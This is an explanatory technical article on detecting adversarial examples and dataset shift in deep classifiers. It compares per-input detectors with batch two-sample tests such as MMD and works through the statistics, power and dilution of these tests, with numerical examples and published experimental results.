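# Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches, and Dataset-Shift Detection as a Defence for Deep Networks

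## Adversarial examples, dataset shift and statistical tests

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs by the animal in them, chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia, or phone apps into malware or harmless software. It learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy depends on new inputs resembling those examples. New inputs can differ because the world changes, as when this winter's X-rays differ from last summer's, or because someone deliberately alters them to get a wrong answer. In both cases the classifier keeps returning labels, and the labels don't show that the classifier has become unreliable.

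A detector runs alongside the classifier and raises an alarm when inputs stop resembling the classifier's training data. Some detectors check each input separately, while others apply a statistical test to a whole batch and give one result for it.

### From pixels to a label

A network takes its input as a list of numbers. For a grey-scale image these are the brightness values of the pixels, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale to run from 0 to 1. The list passes through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces one number per class, the class scores or logits, and a function called softmax turns the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

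$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for panda, gibbon and dog become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. People read these values as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the largest value.

A network's penultimate features are the numbers it computes in the layer just before the class scores. By that layer, the network has discarded much of the pixel detail and kept what helps to separate the classes, so two photographs of pandas in different poses tend to have similar features even though their pixels have little in common. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs its batch detector on these features. A detector can also work on raw pixels or softmax outputs, and the choice matters a good deal.

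### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error, could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. The effect persists despite many attempts to remove it, and theoretical work on it continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

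The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to an input. Most detection experiments measure change by the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single input value, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. Zhou and colleagues use budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, which is one to eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Other measures include L2, the straight-line distance, and L0, the number of altered pixels.

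In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why so small a budget is enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. The effect grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, the score can therefore move by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, while no value in the image changes by more than about 0.03. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by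 adding a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

Three attacks recur in the experiments on detectors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the network's loss (its measure of error on that input): $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one brings the image back inside the budget; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow.
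- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses numerical optimisation to find a small change that sends the input to a class of the attacker's choosing.

All three use the network's gradients, which an outsider would not normally have. An attacker can partly get around this by training a substitute network and using adversarial examples made on it against the original.

Checking for a low softmax probability often fails to detect adversarial examples, because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to alter images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

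The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017, and their best CIFAR-10 network got 46% of images right under their strongest attack. Nine years later, Zhou and colleagues still describe defence against adversarial examples as a long-standing challenge. Detection is an alternative, based on the hope that recognising adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly.

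### Covariate, label and concept shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The training data has a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct labels y, and the deployment data has a joint distribution q(x, y). Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x). The textbook example, from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The same labels still apply, but the network wasn't trained on cartoons.

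In label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the inputs must have changed.

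It would be a mistake to treat the clinic's problem as covariate shift, because the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia changes with prevalence. In an invented example, 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, that probability rises from 0.9% to 32%, even though the symptoms of pneumonia stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a system that learned the name used in one region will mislabel the same drink in a region that uses a different name.

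A detector that has only unlabelled inputs can detect some of these shifts more easily than others. Cartoons change the inputs visibly, and so does the pneumonia wave, which raises the share of patients who cough from 10% to 14% in the invented numbers. Concept shift may not change the inputs at all. In the textbook's extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. The classifier is then wrong about nearly everything, and nobody could discover this from the pictures.

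An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input of a kind the training data did not contain. If a technician sends the pneumonia model an X-ray of a knee, neither of the model's two answers fits it. An adversarial example would be a chest X-ray with pneumonia whose pixels someone has altered to make the model report a healthy patient. It still has a correct label among the model's classes and looks ordinary to a doctor. Each image in the January wave is an ordinary, unaltered chest X-ray, and only the proportions are unusual, so inspecting the images one at a time will not reveal anything wrong.

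Adversarial examples also produce dataset shift when there are enough of them. A stream in which half the images are adversarial has a different distribution from a clean stream. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore included FGSM among the shifts they simulated, altering 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images.

### How a hypothesis test works

The clinic's model normally flags one patient in a thousand on average. The null hypothesis, H0, is that this rate has not changed. To test it, the clinic chooses a statistic, which is a single number computed from the data. Here the statistic is the number of flagged patients among the last 100.

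The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of one or more flags among 100 patients is 9.5%, and the chance of two or more is 0.5%. Before looking at the data, the clinic fixes a significance level, α, usually 0.05 or 0.01, and it rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most α. At α = 0.05, this clinic raises the alarm at two or more flags. When nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

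Power is the probability of an alarm when something has changed. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the clinic will count two or more flags among 100 patients, and so raise an alarm, 96% of the time. If it had tested after only 20 patients, one flag would have been enough for an alarm, and the power would have been 64%. Both tests cap the probability of a false alarm at 5%. The absence of an alarm after 20 patients is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the test would miss a fifty-fold rise in pneumonia more than a third of the time. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error, so power is one minus the Type II error rate.

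The clinic knew its normal rate, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of normal photographs. Detectors therefore use a two-sample test, which directly compares a reference set of trusted clean inputs with the query batch under test. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. A common way to get a p-value is to shuffle the inputs between the two sets. Suppose three reference images have average brightness 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47, three query images have 0.55, 0.58 and 0.61, and the test statistic is the query mean minus the reference mean. There are 20 ways to divide the six images into a reference group and a query group of three each, and all 20 are equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. Only the actual division gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

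Real detectors replace brightness with a richer statistic, most often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from pairwise similarities. The shuffle works the same way, and it still caps false alarms on normal traffic only if the reference images represent that traffic.

### The assumption that detectors share

All these methods assume that inputs that harm the classifier differ measurably from clean data. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued for this assumption by contradiction. A classifier learns an approximation to the true distribution of each class. If the adversarial examples made from a class followed that learned distribution, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so they must follow a different distribution, and a suitable test will detect the difference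 given enough examples.

This proves less than it seems to, because classifiers also get some clean inputs wrong, so an error does not by itself place an input outside the clean distribution. The only certain difference between a batch of successful adversarial examples and a clean batch is the error rate, which can't be computed without the correct labels. Experiments must show whether the batches also differ in something measurable without labels, and by enough to detect in a batch of practical size. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 inputs were often enough against the attacks they tried. They also acknowledged later work that evaded their approach with optimisation-based attacks, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the same weakness in other early statistical detectors.

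The assumption can also fail in the opposite case, when the data change but no harm follows. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions in practice shift constantly and often harmlessly. A two-sample test cannot distinguish a harmless change from an attack if both change its statistic, as Zhou and colleagues note of their own detector.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Family | Input | Output |
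|---|---|---|
| Batch detector | A clean reference set and a query batch | One verdict: the batch does or does not appear to contain adversarial examples |
| Dataset-shift detector | A sample of the original data and an unlabelled sample of current data | One verdict: the distribution has or has not changed |
| Per-input OOD detector | One input | A score for that input, and a decision to accept or reject it |

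Batch detection is often called statistical adversarial detection in the literature. Batch detectors and dataset-shift detectors can run the same two-sample test, and they differ mainly in the purpose of an alarm. Zhou and colleagues want to catch an attack so that the operator can slow down the source of the traffic or call in a human. Rabanser and colleagues want to know whether the model still works on the new data, and they explicitly do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

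Per-input OOD detectors need no batch at run time. A simple one rejects an input if its largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Many detectors of adversarial examples also check one input at a time, passing it as clean or rejecting it as adversarial, as the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes.

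## Judging one input and judging a batch

Unlike a per-input detector, a batch detector has to wait for enough inputs, and its alarm doesn't identify the bad one. It is only worth having if a batch contains information that its inputs lack individually, which is often the case, mostly because of simple arithmetic.

| | Per-input detector | Batch detector |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this input adversarial? | Does this set of inputs differ from clean data? |
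| Data at run time | One input, with a score and threshold fixed in advance | A query batch and a reference set |
| False alarms | A rate per input, which depends on the threshold | A rate per batch, which the two-sample test caps at α |
| Finds the bad input | Yes | No |
| Wait | None | Until the batch is full |

One column gives the false-alarm rate per input, and the other gives it per batch. At a rate of 5%, a per-input detector raises about 50 false alarms on 1,000 clean inputs. A batch detector that splits the same traffic into 20 batches of 50 raises about one, but that alarm covers 50 clean inputs. Both detectors delay about 50 clean inputs on average, but the batch detector delays them all at once rather than throughout the day.

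Grosse and colleagues say the main limitation of statistical tests is that they cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, and accept that this may rule the tests out for some security-critical uses.

### How per-input detectors score an input

Per-input detectors differ mainly in the score that they compare with a threshold. Most scores measure how closely an input resembles clean data.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how close an input lies to the training examples of its supposed class. If the network assigns input x to class t, the kernel density score is the average similarity between the features h(x) and the features of the training examples X_t in that class:

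$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose there is only one feature, σ is 1, and three training images of pandas have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A new panda image with the value 1.1 scores 0.96. An altered gibbon image that the network also labels a panda has the value 3.0. It scores 0.04, so the detector rejects it.

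Feinman and colleagues computed the density score from the features of the last hidden layer, while the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes computing it from the logits. Density works less well for inputs near the boundary between two classes, so the detector also measures uncertainty. It runs the network several times with dropout, which switches off some units at random on each run, and checks how much the outputs vary.

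Feinman and colleagues reported an AUC of 90% or more in some cases. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input, so guessing gives 50%. At 90%, the detector scores the clean input as more suspicious in one pair out of ten.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced as a detection score in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measures how quickly an input gains neighbours as the search radius grows. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, while on a plane it quadruples the number. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

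$$\text{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4. Neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give an LID of 16 because they are about equally far away, which is typical of a point off to the side of the data. The detector computes LID at each layer and feeds the results to a small classifier trained on known adversarial examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on a different network, as someone without access to the target network might.

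EPS-AD, a 2023 detector by Shuhai Zhang and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. It uses the model to estimate the gradient of log p(x), which is the direction in which an image would become more typical of clean data. This gradient tends to be large for images in low-probability regions and small for typical ones, as explained in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient's size at x is |x|, so it is 0 at the centre and 3 at three standard deviations out. EPS-AD adds noise to the input at several levels, averages the gradients, and compares the result with the averages for clean images.

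Grosse and colleagues complemented their batch test with a per-input detector. They gave the classifier an extra output class for adversarial examples and retrained it on batches that were two-thirds ordinary data and one-third adversarial. On MNIST, the retrained classifier detected 99.9% of FGSM images at ε = 0.3 and 84% of images from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Like LID, this approach needs adversarial examples for training, whereas a density score needs only clean data.

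Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery*, report that well-trained detectors still have trouble detecting adversarial images made by generative models, and that improving detection often slows each prediction.

### Setting the threshold

*MDD* (2025), a detector for systems that verify speakers by voice, sets its threshold from clean data alone. It passes each recording through a diffusion model to remove any perturbation, then takes the absolute difference between the verification system's scores for the two versions. This difference should be small for a clean recording. The threshold is the smallest value that keeps the share of clean recordings with larger differences at or below a target. If the target is 1%, at most ten of 1,000 clean recordings may exceed the threshold.

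Zhou and colleagues contrast batch tests with per-input detectors partly because the per-input detectors they discuss don't explicitly control false alarms. This is a limitation of particular designs, and per-input detection can do better. A conformal p-value, for example, ranks the new input's score among the scores of n clean calibration inputs. If c of them are at least as suspicious as the new one, then

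$$p=\frac{1+c}{n+1}$$

When four of 99 calibration inputs are at least as suspicious as the new input, p is 0.05. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the probability that p is at most α is at most α. A batch test gives the same kind of guarantee, but for a whole batch instead of one input.

### One input against fifty

Any such score can be rescaled so that clean inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the rescaled score is normally distributed, and an attack raises its mean by 0.5 without changing its variance. At α = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 1.645. This happens for 5% of clean inputs and about 13% of attacked inputs, so the detector misses most attacks.

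The average score of 50 attacked inputs still has a mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1/√50, or 0.14. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate falls to 1.645 × 0.14, or 0.23, and the average exceeds it about 97% of the time. Detection improves because averaging cancels most of the random variation in the scores but keeps the shift they share.

Running the per-input detector on each of 50 inputs and raising an alarm if any input fails does not match the result of testing the batch as a whole. With a 5% false-alarm rate per input, 50 clean inputs would produce at least one alarm 92% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole set near 5%, each input needs a stricter level of 0.1%, which raises the threshold to 3.09. The chance that at least one of 50 attacked inputs exceeds this threshold is only about 21%.

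Averaging over a batch works less well than testing each input when an attack leaves a strong trace on only a few inputs. If one input in 50 has its mean raised by 5 and the rest are clean, the strict per-input threshold catches it about 97% of the time, while the batch average catches it only 17% of the time. Averaging works better when an attack leaves a weak trace on many inputs.

Another option is to combine the p-values of the 50 inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that Fisher's method, which treats p-values as independent evidence, fails here because all the p-values share one calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new input looks suspicious. The paper also proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid, but that procedure is designed to select individual inputs to reject while limiting the expected share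 of clean ones among them, rather than to test whether the batch as a whole is clean.

*Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) tests a detector that measures the distance from 1, 5, 10 or 20 images to a reference set of up to 100 clean images from the class the network assigned. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, using the energy distance (a close relative of MMD), the AUC rose from 75.9% for single images to 83.1% for sets of 5, 84.6% for sets of 10 and 87.4% for sets of 20. For the C&W attack, which was easier to detect from one image, it rose only from 94.2% to 95.4%.

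More inputs helped, but far less than the normal model predicts. A normally distributed score with an AUC of 75.9% on one input should reach about 99.9% when averaged over 20. Part of the gap may be because the published figures are averages over ten classes and five perturbation sizes, and using 20 inputs helps little when the signal is close to zero. Saha and colleagues also removed the test images that their network misclassified, whereas real traffic would include such inputs.

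### Diluted batches

The 97% power was calculated for a batch in which all 50 inputs were adversarial. If only five are, the average score rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the power falls to about 10%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

To see how large a batch would restore the power, let η be the adversarial fraction, δ the shift in the score of an attacked input, and m the batch size. The average score of the batch rises by ηδ and has a standard deviation of about 1/√m. The probability of an alarm is then

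$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\left(\eta\delta\sqrt{m}-z_\alpha\right)$$

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and z_α is the threshold for a single input, here 1.645. For a power of 97%, the expression in brackets must equal 1.89. Writing z_β for this value and solving for m gives

$$m\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

With δ = 0.5 the first factor is 50. The required batch size therefore grows as one over the square of the adversarial fraction:

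| Adversarial fraction | Batch size for 97% power | Adversarial examples in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The approximation treats the variance of the score as 1 even when the batch mixes clean and adversarial inputs. If each input is adversarial with probability η, the variance is 1 + η(1 − η)δ². At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 this is 1.02, so the error is negligible, but it would matter for an attack with a large δ. The derivation also assumes that the inputs are independent and the clean distribution is known exactly.

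Real detectors estimate the clean distribution from a reference set of n inputs, so nm/(n + m) replaces m. This quantity never exceeds n, so no query batch can provide the equivalent of 5,000 inputs when there are only 1,000 reference images. Reaching 5,000 with 10,000 reference images requires a query batch of 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same inverse-square dependence for the statistics in USAD, provided that each adversarial example still leaves a noticeable trace. The power they measured on mixed batches also falls as the adversarial fraction drops. As the last column of the table shows, an attacker who hides each adversarial example among nine clean inputs can send 500 of them before the risk of detection reaches the level that 50 undiluted ones would have produced. This requires 100 times as much traffic, though other people's ordinary traffic may provide the clean inputs.

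Dilution also makes a per-input detector less useful. Its chance of catching any given adversarial example stays the same, but false alarms far outnumber true ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1,000 queries, of which ten (1%) are adversarial. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a per-input detector raises about 50 false alarms. With the weak score used above, it would catch about one of the ten adversarial examples.

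In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) object that batch detectors assume a set contains either only adversarial examples or only natural inputs. They say this assumption gives the detectors a stronger signal but makes them less practical, because an attacker has no reason to send batches of only adversarial examples.

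Zhou and colleagues reply that the test requires no such assumption. The null hypothesis is only that the window is clean, and the alternative covers any window with a non-zero share of adversarial examples. They are right about false alarms, since α applies to clean windows, which an attacker's mixing strategy doesn't affect. But this doesn't restore the lost power. A test of 50 inputs is still valid when five are adversarial, but in the example it misses the attack nine times out of ten.

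### When clean and harmful inputs overlap

A better score would help both kinds of detector, but any score has limits on a single input. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the supports of the clean and harmful distributions overlap, an input in the overlap could have come from either. A detector that accepts such inputs will miss the harmful ones, and a detector that rejects them will raise false alarms on the clean ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) therefore describes perfect detection as impossible in this case, in the most general setting.

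The normal scores show how large the unavoidable error can be. Suppose half of all inputs are attacked, and the detector's designer knows both distributions exactly. The best rule is to reject scores above 0.25, halfway between the two means, and it is wrong 40% of the time. More training data can't reduce this error, because the designer already knows the distributions.

In practice the designer knows much less, since the training data contains no harmful inputs of the kind that will arrive. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this problem using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, the study of whether a learner can, with high probability, get close to the best possible error given enough examples. They find a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and prove that learning is impossible in several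 scenarios where that condition fails. They add that some conditions of these impossibility results may not hold in practice. For instance, knee X-rays and chest X-rays don't meaningfully overlap, so a detector may be able to separate them.

It is less clear how far this applies to adversarial examples. An altered photograph may contain a pattern of pixels that no camera would record, in which case the supports don't overlap. But a detector reduces each image to a score, and two sets with no images in common can still have overlapping scores. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. If so, using a per-input detector does little to avoid the difficulty of building a robust classifier.

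A batch test only requires the two distributions to differ in something the test statistic measures, so their supports can overlap. A change in proportions is enough, as in the January pneumonia wave. In the normal example, suppose a batch of 50 is equally likely to be all clean or all attacked. Rejecting batches whose average exceeds 0.25 gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time, compared with 40% for single inputs. Each added input reduces the overlap between the distributions of clean and attacked batch averages, but never eliminates it.

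Kaya and colleagues found evidence of this difference in a real network. They tested adversarial examples that individually resembled natural inputs, which is an effective way to evade per-input detectors. In most of the network's layers, batch detectors still flagged these examples in over 60% of tests on batches of 100 inputs. The detectors' false-alarm rate on natural inputs was below 5%.

Each adversarial example in a batch can have the features of some natural input while the batch as a whole lacks the spread and proportions of natural data. Similarly, a single four is an ordinary throw of a die, but fifty fours in a row are not. An attacker who knows about the batch test can try to match the spread and proportions too, and Kaya and colleagues then built an attack that does this.

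### After the alarm

If a detector flags a batch of 50 inputs and only five are adversarial, discarding the batch also loses 45 clean inputs. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, see this as a particular problem where data is scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases. Their system keeps every input, sending batches that look clean straight to the classifier and passing suspicious ones through a denoising network first.

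Zhou and colleagues suggest using a per-input detector as a second stage, after the batch test has found a suspicious window. They also show how to split their batch statistics into one contribution per input, so that an operator can examine the inputs with the largest contributions first. The false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch. The ranking has no guarantee, and it can be a poor guide when the signal in each input is weak. With the normal scores used above, a batch of 50 attacked inputs sets off the alarm 97% of the time, but in a mixed batch a given attacked input outranks a given clean one only 64% of the time.

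## The kernel two-sample test on raw inputs

The examples that averaged 50 scores relied on already having a score that changes under attack. A kernel two-sample test doesn't need such a score because it compares the inputs themselves, and with enough data it detects any difference between two distributions. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed it for general use, such as checking whether two laboratories' measurements of the same tissue can be analysed together. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues applied it to pixels and other raw input values to detect batches of adversarial examples.

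### Turning similarities into a distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance. Apart from the 2, this is the similarity used in the kernel density score. Two inputs one bandwidth σ apart have similarity 0.61.

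Suppose the reference set X has n inputs and the query batch Y has m. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the query batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

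If both sets come from the same distribution, a reference input is on average as similar to a query input as to another reference input, and the estimate is close to zero. If the distributions differ, inputs are on average less similar between the sets than within them, and the estimate tends to be positive.

In a small example with σ = 1, the reference set is {0, 1} and the query batch is {3, 4}. The two numbers in each set are 1 apart, so their similarity is 0.6065. The four distances between the sets are 3, 4, 2 and 3, so the average similarity between them is 0.0395. The squared MMD is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395, or about 1.13.

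The formula leaves out each input's similarity to itself. This makes the estimate correct on average, but it can be negative when the true distance is near zero. Grosse and colleagues used the biased version, which includes the self-similarities and is never negative; it gives 1.53 in the example. When the two sets are the same size, both versions give the same p-value because they rank the possible shuffles in the same order.

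The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest amount by which a function's mean under the first distribution can exceed its mean under the second, where the function is chosen from a certain class of smooth functions. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two have the same mean and variance, so a test that compared only those would miss the difference.

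### From the distance to a verdict

The value 1.13 means little by itself, because multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026). The detector therefore turns the value into a p-value by shuffling, as in the brightness example.

There are six ways to divide the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4 into a reference pair and a query pair. The actual division, with {0, 1} as the reference pair, gives 1.13, and swapping the two pairs gives the same value. The other four divisions give −0.48 or −0.65. Two of the six values are at least as large as 1.13, so the p-value is 1/3. Moving the query numbers further away would not lower it, because 1/3 is the smallest p-value possible with two inputs in each set.

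The brightness test reached a p-value of 1/20 with three images a side because its statistic, a signed difference of means, changes sign when the two sets are swapped. The squared MMD stays the same after a swap, so with equal set sizes its smallest possible p-value is twice as large. With three inputs a side, that is 2/20, or 0.10. Four a side is the smallest equal set size that allows a p-value below 0.05, with a minimum of 2/70, or about 0.029.

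With 50 inputs a side there are about 10²⁹ divisions, so the detector tries a random selection. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) puts the usual number between 100 and 1,000. Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 resamplings. The full procedure is:

1. Pool the reference set and the query batch, and compute the similarity of every pair of inputs.
2. Compute the squared MMD between the two sets.
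3. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "query" among the pooled inputs and compute the squared MMD again. Repeat this B times.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).
5. Raise the alarm if the p-value is at most α.

Reassigning the labels doesn't change the similarities, so the detector can compute them once and reuse them. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, from 4,950 pairs for 100 inputs to about 200 million for 20,000.

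The shuffle caps the false-alarm rate at any batch size, but only if clean inputs are independent. Fifty consecutive frames from one camera resemble each other far more than fifty random photographs do, so they could trigger a false alarm. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* criticises earlier detectors for ignoring dependence, which also arises when an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph.

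There is no similar guarantee of detection. Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed batch size. For example, suppose each query batch is 50 images drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of 2,500 clean images. This distribution is very different from the original because it can produce only those 2,500 images. Yet about 61% of the batches contain no repeats, and those batches look exactly like fresh clean data. The number of inputs a detector needs therefore depends on the attack and can only be found by experiment.

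### Choosing the bandwidth

In the example with {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the squared MMD is practically zero at a bandwidth of 0.1, where every pair is almost completely dissimilar, and below 0.001 at a bandwidth of 100, where every pair is almost identical. When the bandwidth σ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by σ², so the test responds to little except a shift in the mean.

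Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth between these extremes, at the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled data. In the example the median is 2.5, which gives a squared MMD of 0.86. They call this rule a heuristic and describe the best choice of bandwidth as an open research problem. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) describes the median rule as a reasonable default.

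The choice of bandwidth can't fully compensate for the number of dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) applied the test to two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate. The median rule gave the highest power of the bandwidths tried, but at every bandwidth the power fell as coordinates were added. The distributions don't differ in the extra coordinates, which only add random variation to every distance. In a second experiment, with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, bandwidths larger than the median worked better.

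The test can work on high-dimensional data. Gretton and colleagues compared healthy and tumour tissue using 25 samples of each, with 12,600 measurements per sample, and the test missed the difference in only 1% of trials. The size of the difference relative to the ordinary variation between inputs matters more than the dimension, so attacks designed to change each input as little as possible are harder to detect.

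### The 2017 experiments

Grosse and colleagues tried the detector on three datasets. MNIST images have 784 pixels each. DREBIN contains 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malware, and the researchers described each app by 955 yes-or-no features. MicroRNA contains 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer cases, with five measurements per sample.

They attacked neural networks with FGSM and JSMA. They attacked support vector machines, which here separate classes with a flat boundary, by pushing inputs across that boundary. Decision trees classify an input by asking a series of questions about its features. To attack them, they changed a feature tested where the path to the correct answer splits from a path to a wrong one.

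For each batch size, they ran the test 200 times on fresh random samples, with α = 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests detected it. With 95% confidence, 200 detections out of 200 imply a power of at least about 98.5%. Clean data passed about 95% of the time, as expected at this α.

The table gives the smallest batch of adversarial examples that met this standard.

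| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

The two poor results on MNIST come from attacks that change few pixels. JSMA changed about 20 on average and the decision tree attack about one. Grosse and colleagues also measured the MMD on sets of 1,000 images. Two clean sets were 0.105 apart, because the biased estimate is above zero even when the distribution has not changed. FGSM with ε = 0.275 raised the distance to 0.603, but JSMA only to 0.14. The decision tree attack gave 0.1, slightly less than the distance between the clean sets.

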